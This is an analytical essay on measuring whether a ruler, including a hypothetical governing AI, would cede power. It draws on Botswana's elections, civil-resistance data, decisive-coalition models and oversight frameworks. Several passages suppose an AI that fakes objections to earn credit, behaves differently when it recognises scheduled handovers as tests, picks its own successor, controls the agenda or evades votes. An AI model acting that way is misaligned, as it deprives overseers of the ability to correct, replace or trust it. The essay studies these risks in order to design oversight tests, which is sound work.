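Judging earlier years by later events is risky too, as the team admitted. A party that accepts defeat today might have refused to 20 years ago. Malaysia's ruling coalition accepted defeat in 2018, but that is weak evidence of what it would have done in 1975. Masisi's concession is likewise good evidence about the BDP in 2024 but much weaker evidence about the party Holm described.

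### What one accepted defeat adds

Suppose an observer in 2023 thinks the BDP is equally likely to leave office or to refuse if it loses an election. If a party as popular as the BDP wins each election with probability 0.9, it wins twelve in a row with probability $0.9^{12}$, or about 0.28, whatever it would do after a defeat. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one account divided by its probability under the other, is therefore 0.28/0.28, or 1. Her estimate stays at 50%, as it would after a hundred victories.

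A winning streak can even be evidence that a ruling party would refuse to leave office if it lost. Such a party has a reason to tilt the rules or to hold only elections it expects to win. If tilting the rules raises its chance of winning each election to 0.98, it wins twelve in a row with probability 0.78. The likelihood ratio then drops to 0.36, and the observer's estimate that the party would leave falls from 50% to 26%.

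Now suppose instead that both kinds of party are equally likely to lose, and the BDP loses and goes. A willing party accepts defeat 95% of the time. An unwilling one accepts it 10% of the time, perhaps because the army will not back it. The likelihood ratio is 9.5, and

$$P(\text{willing} \mid \text{accepted defeat}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.10 \times 0.5} \approx 0.90$$

These probabilities are made up, but any plausible ones would make a single accepted defeat more informative than the twelve victories. The observer still would not know whether the party left because it respected the result or because it doubted that it could stay in power. The second explanation would be more reassuring to someone who wants to know whether people can remove a ruler against its will.

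### How many defeats are enough?

Surgeons have a similar problem when an operation has gone well every time so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind them that zero complications in $n$ patients does not mean zero risk. With 95% confidence, the risk could be as high as about $3/n$, provided that $n$ is above 30. The rule comes from asking how high the failure rate $p$ could be before a run of $n$ successes became a one-in-twenty event:

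$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For a ruler, a failure is a refusal to accept defeat.

| Defeats accepted, none refused | Highest refusal rate still plausible | What 3/n gives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no useful limit |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |

The top row is much less encouraging than the observer's 90% because she assumed only two kinds of party, one that nearly always yields and one that hardly ever does, while the table allows for every kind in between. Defeats also accumulate slowly. A country that held elections every five years and voted out its government each time would need 150 years to reach thirty defeats.

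The calculation also assumes that the ruler faces the same decision at every defeat, but real defeats differ. Przeworski (2014), in *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, examined about 3,000 elections since 1788. On average it took nine elections for power to change hands the first time, 3.4 more for the second and 2.3 more for the third. He thinks the gaps shrink partly because a government that has seen its rivals leave peacefully is less afraid to leave itself. If so, $3/n$ is too high for a country where peaceful transfers have become a habit.

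It can also be too optimistic, because conditions may get worse. Elections in Chile ended in 1973 after five changes of power, and in Italy in 1922 after six. Not every such breakdown began with a ruler refusing to accept defeat, but they show that a few peaceful handovers do little to guarantee another in a new kind of crisis.

### Conceding what does not matter

A ruler that wanted a good record could give way often on small matters and never on large ones. The BDP built part of such a record, though not necessarily on purpose. In the 1984 elections, the main opposition party won both parliamentary seats in the capital and took control of every urban council but one. The BDP let its opponents run these towns, but Cheibub and colleagues still could not say whether it would give up national power, which it did only 40 years after those elections.

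A governing AI could build a much longer record. Suppose it has lost 3,000 local votes, mostly on street names and park opening hours, and obeyed every one. The formula then puts its refusal rate below 0.1%. But if only three of those defeats limited its own power, the upper limit on its refusal rate for such defeats is 63%, and the other 2,997 do not lower it.

The likelihood ratio is a better way to count. The table compares an AI that would accept any lawful decision with one that accepts a decision only when its own position is safe. The probabilities are again illustrative, and each row starts from an estimate of 50%.

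| What the AI concedes | Accepts any decision | Protects its position | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name of a bridge | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 50% |
| A housing-allowance cut it had defended | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Control of its data centres | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 90% |

The ratios for a thousand bridges multiply to 1, so the bridges can be left out. An independent office could record two things about each of the other concessions.

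The office should work out what a ruler lost by conceding, whether money, authority over some area of policy, or the ability to reverse the decision later. It should judge this from the consequences, because a ruler can exaggerate how much it minds. For example, an AI that hands over its data centres has given up little if it keeps a second set abroad.

A concession is also stronger evidence if the ruler resisted first. If an AI argued against a proposal, forecast bad results, lost the vote and carried out the decision, people have overruled it. If it never objected, it may have wanted the same thing. Masisi's concession scores highly both for what he gave up, the presidency, and for his resistance. According to Anim, he had earlier used public resources and the intelligence service against his rivals. However, resistance is easy to fake, and an AI that earned credit for it might learn to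 object to trivial decisions, such as street names. Resistance should therefore add weight only to concessions in which the ruler gave up something important. A ruler also shouldn't earn more credit for obstructing a decision than for arguing openly and then complying.

Przeworski once told a reformer in Poland's Communist Party that it would lose a competitive election. The man replied that what mattered was "what we would lose", not whether they would lose. Rulers who fear prison or death have reason to cling to power, so a sensible constitution makes defeat survivable. But that safety also makes conceding easier, so each concession is less informative. A society could promise a defeated AI system that nobody would delete it and that it could compete for the job again. The system would probably then be more likely to step down, but people would learn less about what it would do if the stakes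 were higher. The promise still seems worth making, because a peaceful handover matters more than what people could learn from it.

### Rulers who deserve to win

Knutsen and Wig (2015), in *Government Turnover and the Effects of Regime Type*, point out that strong economic growth makes governments less likely to lose elections. Under the alternation rule, a young democracy that grows quickly may therefore count as a dictatorship only because its popular government has not lost yet. Researchers who use the rule may then underestimate how much democracy helps growth.

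Anim's broader complaint is that turnover is an unfair test because it overlooks local habits of accountability, such as the *kgotla*, a public assembly where Tswana chiefs had to listen to their people. In 1974, when his party had 85% of the vote, Botswana's first president, Seretse Khama, refused widespread demands to merge all the parties into one. Observers could have counted that as evidence half a century before the BDP lost. It was real evidence, because Khama gave up a guarantee of future victories, but with that much support he had little need of one. The *kgotla* also existed under his son Ian, president from 2008 to 2018, whom critics accused of "creeping authoritarianism". After Masisi conceded, it was much easier to tell whether accountability or authoritarianism would prevail.

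The objection seems stronger for an AI. If the system governs better than any available alternative, voters may never have good reason to remove it. Calling it a dictator because it was never voted out would be perverse, and voting it out just to see what happened could lead to deaths.

The easiest fix is to replace Cheibub and colleagues' label, "dictatorship", with "unknown", which is roughly what their flag meant. "Unknown" implies neither guilt nor innocence, and even an excellent AI would stay in that category for as long as it kept winning. To move it out, people need occasions on which it can lose without having governed badly.

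### Votes on matters of taste and value

Some questions have no expert answer, such as whether a city should replace its slow old trams with faster buses, whether a country should close its shops on Sundays, or whether it should flood a much-loved valley for cheaper electricity. An expert can say how many minutes the buses would save, but not how much the trams are worth to the people who ride them. If the AI recommends the buses and a binding vote goes the other way, the AI has lost without anyone having to prove it wrong.

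An AI loses little when it is outvoted on trams, so such votes are mostly weak evidence that people can still oppose it. A few value questions affect its power, such as how much efficiency people would give up to keep judges human, and how long the AI should govern before it must ask for a new mandate. The AI has no special authority on these questions, and it may have a lot to lose.

To make the votes useful, an independent body would publish the AI's recommendation before each one and check afterwards whether the AI had carried out the result. Someone other than the AI would also have to decide which questions go to a vote, or the AI could keep every important question off the ballot by calling it technical. And if the AI can persuade most voters beforehand, it will never lose. A long run of votes that matched its recommendations would not show whether people could still defeat it, just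 as the BDP's twelve victories did not show whether voters could remove the party.

### Scheduled handovers

A society can also set a date by which a ruler must leave, however well that ruler has done. Since 1997 Botswana has limited presidents to ten years in office. Ian Khama left after his two terms, although his party was still winning elections. Elections can't show whether a ruler who always wins would accept defeat, but it is obvious when a ruler stays past a deadline.

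An AI could start by handing over one function at a time. For example, the system that allocates a region's hospital beds might pass the job to human staff, or to another developer's software, for three months every year. This would show whether the AI gave up control and whether anyone else could still do the work. Patients might suffer if the replacements were worse, so it would make sense to start with less dangerous functions and let the new staff train alongside the AI first.

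Temporary handovers share the weakness of small concessions. An AI due to return in three months loses little by complying. Evaluation awareness adds to the problem, because a handover on a published date is easy to recognise as a test. Some handovers should therefore have no end date, with the AI returning only if people vote to bring it back.

It also matters who takes over. Ian Khama chose Masisi as his successor, so the presidency passed to a new person but stayed with the BDP. The two men later fell out, and Khama backed one of the parties that opposed the BDP in 2024. A governing AI could choose a more dependable successor, such as a copy of itself or a new model that it had trained. Two such systems could contest elections against each other for a century and accept every defeat, and power would never pass to anyone else. An outside body would need to confirm that the outgoing AI neither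 built nor chose its successor, and can no longer give it instructions, before a handover could count as a real transfer of power.

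## Strikes, mass protest and soldiers who will not shoot

Elections and scheduled handovers work only if the ruler accepts them. If it doesn't, people have to make staying in charge too difficult, usually by persuading others to stop working or fighting for the ruler. In Leipzig on the evening of 9 October 1989, about 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen stood ready to stop a march but did not fire.

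Many people had expected the security forces to shoot. Three days earlier, a militia commander had written in the local newspaper that his men would defend socialism with weapons if necessary, and hospitals had prepared for casualties. But some militiamen refused to turn out, and about 70,000 people marched, far more than the week before. Many of the marchers had hidden their opposition for years. Three secretaries of the district party leadership joined the conductor Kurt Masur and two others in an appeal for calm, which loudspeakers broadcast across the city. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting district party chief, called Egon Krenz of the Politburo in Berlin for a decision, and Krenz promised to call back. With the crowd already moving, the local commanders pulled their forces back and told them to act only in self-defence. Krenz called to approve this after the danger had passed.

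No order to shoot came in Leipzig, so nobody there disobeyed one. The officials there were unsure whether their men would obey or the leadership in Berlin would back them, and they decided not to risk it. It is hard to say which doubt mattered more. The size of the crowd probably mattered too, since police had used force against smaller protests in the preceding days.

### What 323 campaigns have in common

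*Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 paper by the political scientists Stephan and Chenoweth, compares 323 resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006. It defines a campaign as a series of observable, continuous actions in pursuit of a political goal, with recognisable leaders and often a name, so a spontaneous riot does not count. Nearly all the campaigns aimed to bring down a regime, end a foreign occupation or secede, which leaves out movements such as the American civil rights campaign.

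A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. It counted as a limited success if it won significant concessions, such as local power-sharing, but not the goal itself. All other campaigns counted as failures. By this standard, 53% of nonviolent campaigns and 26% of violent ones succeeded.

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019, of which 565 had ended. It counts a campaign as successful only if it succeeded within a year of its peak.

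| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns, % | Violent campaigns, % |
|---|---|---|
| Success, 1900–2019 | 51 | 26 |
| Limited success, 1900–2019 | 16 | 12 |
| Failure, 1900–2019 | 33 | 61 |
| Success since 2010 | under 34 | 8 |

Stephan and Chenoweth also recorded defections by the security forces, meaning large-scale failures to carry out a regime's orders rather than a few desertions. Defections occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. They write that defections made nonviolent campaigns 46 times more likely to succeed, but the 46 is an odds ratio. It compares successes per failure with and without defections, after adjusting for other factors, and such ratios can be much larger than the change in probability. Defections could at most have roughly tripled the probability of success. Of 100 nonviolent campaigns, about 53 succeeded, about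 25 of them without defections. Even if all 47 failed campaigns also had no defections, 25 of the 72 campaigns without them succeeded, or 35%.

Soldiers may also desert a ruler because he is already losing. Stephan and Chenoweth make no firm causal claim, because their data contain only one observation per campaign and do not show whether the defections or the turning point came first. They had expected peaceful methods to make defections more likely, but found no significant effect. One explanation they offer is that civilian officials can change sides while the army stays obedient, as in many of the revolutions of 1989. The three party secretaries in Leipzig are an example.

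### Why campaigns have failed more often since 2010

From the 1960s until about 2010, more than 40% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, with a peak of 65% in the 1990s. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, find that the decline began as early as 2001. Figures for recent years are less detailed. The latest version of the data ends in 2021, according to *The Breakdown with Erica Chenoweth and Steve Levitsky (Ninth Session)*, an event page from Harvard's Ash Center. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* says that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have been defeated, but it does not define defeat, and its figure covers a narrower group of movements than the 34% does. The Ash Center's 2025 commentary, *Countering Autocratization*, still lists successes in South Korea, Guatemala and Bangladesh, alongside struggling movements in Hong Kong, Georgia and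 Venezuela.

Governments may have become better at resisting nonviolent campaigns. Waging Nonviolence (2017) reports three methods that Chenoweth thinks they have refined: keeping elites loyal, infiltrating and dividing movements, and strengthening their public claims to legitimacy. Peace Science Digest reports that 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 met some lethal violence, up from 80% between 1900 and 2006, although mass killings have become rarer in recent years.

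In the 2020 article, however, Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Social media made marches quick to arrange, and organisers relied on them more and on strikes less, although strikes, which take longer to prepare, do more damage. The share of nonviolent movements with a violent fringe rose from about a third to more than half. Chenoweth doubts that today's regimes are simply stronger, because observers tend to call a regime unshakeable until it falls and then decide that it was weak all along.

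The two kinds of explanation are hard to separate. Online organising lets the police identify organisers, which may keep crowds small, and government infiltrators commit some of the violence at the fringes.

### Disputes about the data

A movement that the police break up in its first week will probably never appear in a list of major campaigns. Stephan and Chenoweth call this bias towards success the main limitation of their study. They asked experts to name failed campaigns the study had missed, and they repeated their tests on the nonviolent campaigns alone. Those steps help, but the list will still leave out movements the experts never heard of.

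The same bias could explain part of the recent decline. Suppose 50 large campaigns and 50 small ones begin in a decade, and 60% of the large ones and 10% of the small ones succeed. If researchers hear of all the large ones but only ten of the small ones, they record 31 successes in 60 campaigns, or 52%. If phones and social media then let them hear of every small campaign, the recorded success rate falls to 35%, although only the reporting has changed. Chenoweth thinks better reporting may be one reason the number of recorded campaigns has grown, but nobody knows how much of the decline it explains.

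Comparing violent with nonviolent campaigns raises further problems. Stephan and Chenoweth took most of the violent campaigns from a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and the nonviolent ones from the research literature and expert advice, so the two groups may differ in more than their methods. They classify a campaign as nonviolent if it was primarily so, and as violent if it committed a significant amount of violence, and they acknowledge that these labels simplify. Some movements, such as the African National Congress, used both methods, and about 40% of the nonviolent campaigns in the 2020 count had a violent fringe.

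In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalyse the data and argue that some results were misreported in ways that favoured civil resistance. If they are right, the claim that peaceful campaigns do better than violent ones is in doubt.

The best-known claim from this research is the "3.5% rule", which holds that no government has withstood a challenge in which 3.5% of the population mobilised against it at the peak. In the imaginary country of 40 million adults, that would be 1.4 million people. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, describes it as a tendency rather than a law. Bahrain's movement of 2011–2014 failed although more than 6% of the population took part, and the Center for American Progress lists Brunei in 1962 as a second exception. Most successful movements never reached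 3.5%. Chenoweth adds that organisation and leadership probably matter as much as numbers, and often come first. A movement that gathered 1.4 million marchers without them could still fail.

### Whose cooperation the ruler needs

Crowds matter partly because they encourage other people to stop cooperating. Sharp's list of the sources of power, described earlier, implies that some of those people matter far more than others. Chenoweth's examples include Serbian security forces who would not shoot at demonstrators in 2000, white business owners who began to support the anti-apartheid movement after strikes and boycotts, and the professional associations that stopped cooperating with Sudan's government in 2019. In February 2020, Hong Kong hospital workers went on strike to make the government close the border with mainland China and keep out the coronavirus. The government closed all but three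 crossings. The strikers were demanding much less than a government's resignation, and the epidemic gave the authorities their own reasons to agree.

East Timor's struggle against Indonesia is a harder case, because Indonesia could run the territory without much help from the Timorese. By 1980 the Indonesian army had destroyed most of the armed resistance, and nearly a third of the population had died. The Timorese turned mainly to peaceful protest in the late 1980s. In November 1991 Indonesian troops fired on a funeral procession in the capital, Dili, and killed more than 200 people. Foreign journalists saw the shooting, and a British film-maker recorded it.

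The Timorese had little leverage of their own over Indonesia's president, Suharto, so after the massacre they concentrated on people whose cooperation he did need. They worked with Indonesian students and opposition groups, and climbed embassy fences in Jakarta to appeal to the governments whose aid supported him. Suharto fell in 1998 after a largely nonviolent struggle in Indonesia. His successor, facing foreign pressure and economic difficulty, allowed a referendum in which almost 80% of voters chose independence.

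### When machines replace the people who might refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this leverage even if no rights are repealed. In its account, voting and other deliberate choices only partly explain why states and economies stay responsive to people. They also stay responsive because they cannot function without human labour. Governments tax wages, so they have reason to keep workers educated and productive. They also need officials to carry out laws and soldiers to enforce them, and those people can refuse, or stand aside while others overthrow the government.

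If AI systems do most of the work, the government can tax their profits instead of workers' wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to citizens because they depend less on taxpayers. Automated police and weapons would replace the soldiers who might refuse to shoot, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it grew. All of this could happen while people can still vote and march, and without a hostile AI or a plot. A country that keeps people in these roles may fall behind its rivals, and officials may prefer machines that do not take bribes or form factions.

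A simple calculation shows how a strike could lose its force. Let $v$ be what a service is worth to the ruler each day, $w$ the share of the work that strikers normally do, $d$ the number of days they can hold out, and $s$ the share of their work that machines can take over. The strike costs the ruler

$$L = v\,w\,d\,(1 - s)$$

Suppose the service is worth $10 million a day, the strikers do 60% of the work, and they can last 20 days. Without machines, the strike costs $120 million, so a ruler who would lose $50 million by giving in has reason to give in. If machines can do 70% of the strikers' work, the strike costs $36 million and the ruler can wait. Waiting becomes cheaper than giving in once machines can do about 58% of the strikers' work, well before they can replace everyone. Real strikes are more complicated, because a week without electricity does far more than seven times the harm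 of a day without it, and a few workers whom no machine can replace may still be able to stop everything.

### Ownership, law and machines that refuse orders

One reply to this argument is that every citizen could own shares in the AI companies. Citizens would then have an income that did not depend on wages, and the government would still be taxing them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that share ownership or a basic income could keep people prosperous. But a worker can withhold her labour by staying at home, while a shareholder who wants to withhold her capital needs a court to recognise her claim and somebody to enforce it. If AI systems do both, she depends on the cooperation of the ruler she is trying to oppose.

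The law could also require that humans hold certain posts, for example by allowing only human officers to make arrests or use lethal force. That would preserve some leverage for as long as the law lasted. But human officers would cost more and act more slowly than machines, so every budget and every security scare would bring pressure to make an exception.

A third possibility is to build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders. These might be a better or a worse safeguard than soldiers. Suppose a government sends 100 units against a crowd, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%, and one unit's refusal may encourage others. If all 100 run copies of the same AI model and receive the same order, they may all decide alike, with a 95% chance that none refuses. But if developers could make the model refuse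 such orders reliably, the government would have no unit that would obey to send instead.

Much would then depend on who decides what is lawful. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) points out that AI systems that obey and enforce the law could entrench a government that wrote the law to keep itself in power. A law-following machine would carry out a legal order that a human soldier might refuse because he thinks it is wrong. Giving machines a conscience of their own would solve that problem, but it would also require trusting their judgment about when to disobey people.

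In a comment on GideonF's essay, David Manheim questioned how much control people have now. He said that a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy cannot reliably get a particular data centre switched off, because laws protect its owner, and that wealth gave some people outsized power long before AI. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that he also sees continuity with older trends, but that his co-author David Duvenaud would stress how much changes once people become redundant. Manheim's point is a reason to measure people's leverage before AI takes over a function as well as afterwards, because otherwise people might blame the AI for taking away a power they never had.

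### Could the country run without it?

People have some power over a governing AI if it needs them, or if they can manage without it. An independent office could check whether the AI needs them by examining electricity, water, payments, food deliveries, tax collection and the AI's own data centres. For each one, it could ask which workers would stop the service by leaving, how soon it would stop, and how quickly machines could replace them. The number of these workers also matters. If forty technicians keep the data centres running, they have enormous leverage, but the AI could buy their loyalty for far less than that of 40,000 railway workers.

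Whether people can manage without the AI depends on how long the country could run without it before serious harm began, and how long people would need to take over. The figures below are invented.

| Service | Days before serious harm if the AI stopped | Days people would need to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1 | 30 |
| Payments | 3 | 10 |
| Bus timetables | 30 | 5 |
| Tax collection | 90 | 60 |

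This country could credibly threaten to switch off the AI that collects its taxes, but not the one that balances its electricity supply. GideonF describes how people could leave an off-switch unused, even if the AI would obey it, because shutting the system down would do too much damage. Competition might also deter them, since a company or country that used its switch could fall behind those that did not. The office should add up the staff that all the services would need, because each emergency plan may rely on the same few hundred retired engineers.

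Counting police and soldiers can mislead, because a country with 50,000 soldiers may also have 2,000 armed drones that are able to clear a square by themselves. A better measure is the smallest number of people who would have to agree before the ruler could disperse a crowd of 70,000. In Leipzig it was probably in the thousands. If it were twelve, the ruler would only have to find twelve people who would agree. Somebody who approves each target in a few seconds should not count. The office should also find out what happened to officers who refused orders in the past, because officers will seldom use a right to refuse if doing so ends their careers.

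Emergency plans are easy to write, so people would have to practise them. RAND, a research organisation, has likewise called for tests of whether a function handed to AI can be taken back. An outside body could choose a region and a service, disconnect the AI without warning, and leave the ordinary staff to run the service long enough to use up stored fuel or cash. The staff must have no way to reach the AI, or they will quietly ask it for help. The outside body should decide beforehand what counts as success, for example that 95% of homes have water and no hospital loses power.

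The first exercises should be small, with a way to reconnect the AI if lives are at risk. Exercises would have to continue for as long as the AI governed, because skills fade and experienced staff retire. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) predicts that people's capacity to contest AI decisions will decay past recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards. Those estimates come from a simulation, not from observing any institution, and regular exercises would give a country its own figures. If staff took two days to restore the water supply one year and nine days five years later, the country would be losing its ability to do without the AI, regardless of what its constitution said about switching the AI off.

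## Counting who can decide: proposals for measuring human power

The number of people who must agree before a ruler can clear a square of protesters measures people's power over one kind of order. Several researchers want to measure people's power over public decisions in general. An independent office could then notice if that power was shrinking, even while elections, appeals and the right to protest stayed the same.

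### Decisive coalitions

In social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups decide, a decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle a collective choice if they agree, whatever others want. The coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. Any four are also decisive, but not minimal, because they could lose one member and still have a majority.

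Counting these coalitions can show that someone with a vote has no power. In 1965 the lawyer John Banzhaf analysed the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York. Its six supervisors held 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three supervisors with the most votes could pass a motion, so the other three could never change the result, even though one of them held 21 votes.

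Moon and Boudreaux (2026), both at RAND, apply the idea to AI in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They propose tracking over time how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways AI could erode human power. Institutions could give fewer people a part in decisions, AI systems could gain decision-making power of their own, or AI could shape which options reach the people who decide.

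In their model, the erosion ends when a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The same group then settles everything, whereas in most countries different groups settle different matters, such as legislators setting taxes and jurors deciding verdicts. If the coalition has one member, that member is what the economist Kenneth Arrow called a dictator. But the condition also fits a council of five people who can rank one option above another only if all five agree, so an auditor has to check both whether there is only one coalition and who is in it.

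In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might never get their power back. The AI systems would have to agree to return it, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from thousands of institutions would be costly. All three are plausible, but they are claims about institutions and skills, which counting coalitions cannot establish. The exercises in running a water supply without the AI would be a better test of whether people have lost the skills.

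### A council of five

Suppose a council of five members, A, B, C, D and E, decides by majority. Its minimal decisive coalitions are the ten groups of three: ABC, ABD, ABE, ACD, ACE, ADE, BCD, BCE, BDE and CDE. AI systems then replace the members one at a time. The table shows who makes up the ten coalitions at each stage.

| AI members | Three humans | Two humans, one AI | One human, two AIs | Three AIs |
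|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each of the ten minimal coalitions always has three members, and each seat always belongs to six of them, so only the mix of people and AI systems in the coalitions changes. The first AI member removes six of the ten all-human coalitions. After the second, people can still decide on their own, but only if all three agree. After the third, people can no longer decide on their own, and the AI systems can decide without any human vote.

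If two human members leave and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can decide. The number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three, and their size from three to two. Every member is still human, so an auditor who tracked only the human share would miss this change.

The table assumes that the AI members decide separately. If three of them are copies of one model and always vote alike, that model decides every motion. The council has then reached RAND's end state, although a count of seats still gives ten coalitions of three. Two copies that always vote alike also have extra weight. If the three humans vote independently, as if by tossing coins, the copies' joint vote settles the result 75% of the time and each human's vote 25%. In a council of five independent members, each member's vote settles it 37.5% of the time.

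Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for matters such as military decisions and critical infrastructure. In the council with three AI members, requiring at least one human vote for every decision would remove the all-AI coalition and leave the other nine. The two humans could then block any proposal by voting together, but they would still need an AI's vote to pass their own proposals, including any to change course.

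### When an AI chooses the options

Now suppose all five members are human and an AI only prepares the agenda. The council can keep the housing allowance, cut it, or replace it with vouchers. A and B prefer keeping it, then cutting it, then vouchers. C and D prefer cutting it, then vouchers, then keeping it. E prefers vouchers, then keeping it, then cutting it. If the council votes on two options at a time, keeping the allowance beats cutting it by three to two, cutting it beats vouchers by four to one, and vouchers beat keeping it by three to two.

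The AI can get any of the three results by choosing the order of the votes. If the council first chooses between keeping and cutting the allowance, keeping it wins and then loses to vouchers. If the council first chooses between vouchers and keeping the allowance, vouchers win and then lose to the cut. If it first chooses between the cut and vouchers, the cut wins and then loses to keeping the allowance.

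This trick works only when preferences run in a circle and members vote sincerely. Leaving an option out works in more situations. Boudreaux calls this kind of agenda control the subtlest of the three routes, because people never learn about the options that the AI excludes.

Whether RAND's metrics would reveal this depends on which choices the auditor counts. For choices among the options on the ballot, there are still ten all-human coalitions of three. But if she also counts options that the AI could leave off, nothing can pass unless the AI puts it forward and three members support it. Each minimal coalition then includes the AI and has four members instead of three. If she tracked only coalition size, she would conclude that power had become more widely shared.

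Letting any two council members add an option would remove the AI from those coalitions, because three members could propose and pass something without it, though they would still have to think of it themselves. To find out what the AI omits, the auditor could ask a separate team to draw up options for a random sample of decisions and let the council vote on the combined list. If the council chose one of the team's additions in 30 of 200 cases, the AI's selection was probably affecting about 15% of results.

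Human officials have gained power in much the same way. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how emperors of China's Tang dynasty bypassed their slow civil service and used palace eunuchs as messengers to move military orders quickly. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor read first, so he still made the final decisions, but on matters they had selected.

Niu also found that between 2016 and 2024, countries with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu suggests that these administrations deal with failures internally before the public can see them. They may also have fewer failures, and a count of recorded incidents cannot distinguish the two explanations.

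### Whether overseers can judge the ruler

A council with five human members has little control over an AI if none of them can tell a good proposal from a bad one. Rost therefore considers whether overseers can judge the AI independently. Rost's framework sets six conditions for any AI with a role in government:

- Legitimacy: people can assess the reasons for its decisions and could reasonably accept them.
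- Accountability: it has to explain its conduct to a body that can impose consequences.
- Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down.
- Non-domination: people can effectively contest its decisions, and those who are entitled to override it are able to do so in practice.
- Subsidiarity: it handles only what lower levels of government cannot.
- Resilience: the rest of government can carry on if it fails.

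An arrangement is inadequate if it fails on legitimacy, accountability or contestability. In ordinary institutions, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint a replacement. Rost argues that all three would fail together under an AI far more capable than its overseers. The overseers would have to understand the AI's reasons, assess its performance and recognise an arbitrary decision, and Rost treats these abilities as forms of the same capacity for independent judgment.

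People can lose one of the three abilities and still have another, though. Overseers who cannot follow the AI's housing forecast can still count the homes that builders finish, as long as the AI does not control the count. Contesting a decision may require even less. Voters can reject a plan or dismiss a government without proving that it was wrong, and an AI that had to obey them would not hold uncontrolled power. They might remove a good ruler by mistake, so the power to vote protects their freedom better than their welfare. It also protects them only if the AI cannot evade the vote, and Rost would doubt that a system that capable could be held to it.

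Rost also assumes a single AI, and acknowledges that several systems checking one another could change the analysis. Rival AI systems could search the ruler's decisions for mistakes and show the overseers evidence they can check, such as a payslip or a wrong figure in a forecast. These rivals might not need to be as capable as the ruler, since finding one mistake is often easier than making a good plan. In the debate experiments, advisers arguing opposite sides made people's judgments more accurate, although people still made many errors.

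The assistants help more if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three assistants misses 20% of the ruler's errors. If they miss errors independently, only 0.8% of the errors get past all three. But if they learned from the same data, all three might miss the same 15% or more. An auditor could measure this overlap by planting errors, but she could plant only errors she understood herself.

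Overseers who cannot judge the ruler may also be unable to tell which assistant is honest, and would then depend on the assistants as they had depended on the ruler. Rost's conclusion is therefore most convincing for overseers who have no independent help. If they have good help, the link between legitimacy, accountability and contestability becomes an advantage, because anything that improves the overseers' judgment strengthens all three.

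Rost argues that the framework produces mixed results when applied to existing institutions, in reply to the possible objection that a framework built from democratic theory was bound to reject rule by a superior mind. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) extends the test to more institutions, rating six arrangements on a four-point scale. These range from oversight of sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies. Legitimacy and non-domination were more consistently under strain than corrigibility and resilience.

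The sentencing case fits the theory poorly. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, does barely better than untrained volunteers. Rost still rates legitimacy, accountability and non-domination as strained, largely because the developer keeps its method secret and defendants have no proper way to challenge the score. These three conditions can evidently weaken together without a large gap in ability between the program and people. Ordinary law could repair most of the damage here by requiring disclosure and a right to challenge the score, but disclosure would do little for people facing an AI whose reasoning nobody could follow.

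Rost made all 36 ratings alone and presents the patterns as hypotheses. The arrangements that oversee the most capable AI tend to have the weakest institutions, so six cases cannot show whether the AI's capability or the institutions' weakness causes the strain.

### How many outcomes a person can bring about

Some AI researchers define power as the ability to achieve many different goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues, who studied why AI systems might seek power, built a measure called POWER on this idea. To calculate it, they work out how well someone in a given situation could do at each of a wide range of possible goals if she always made the best choice, then average the results. A prisoner would score low because she could achieve few of the goals.

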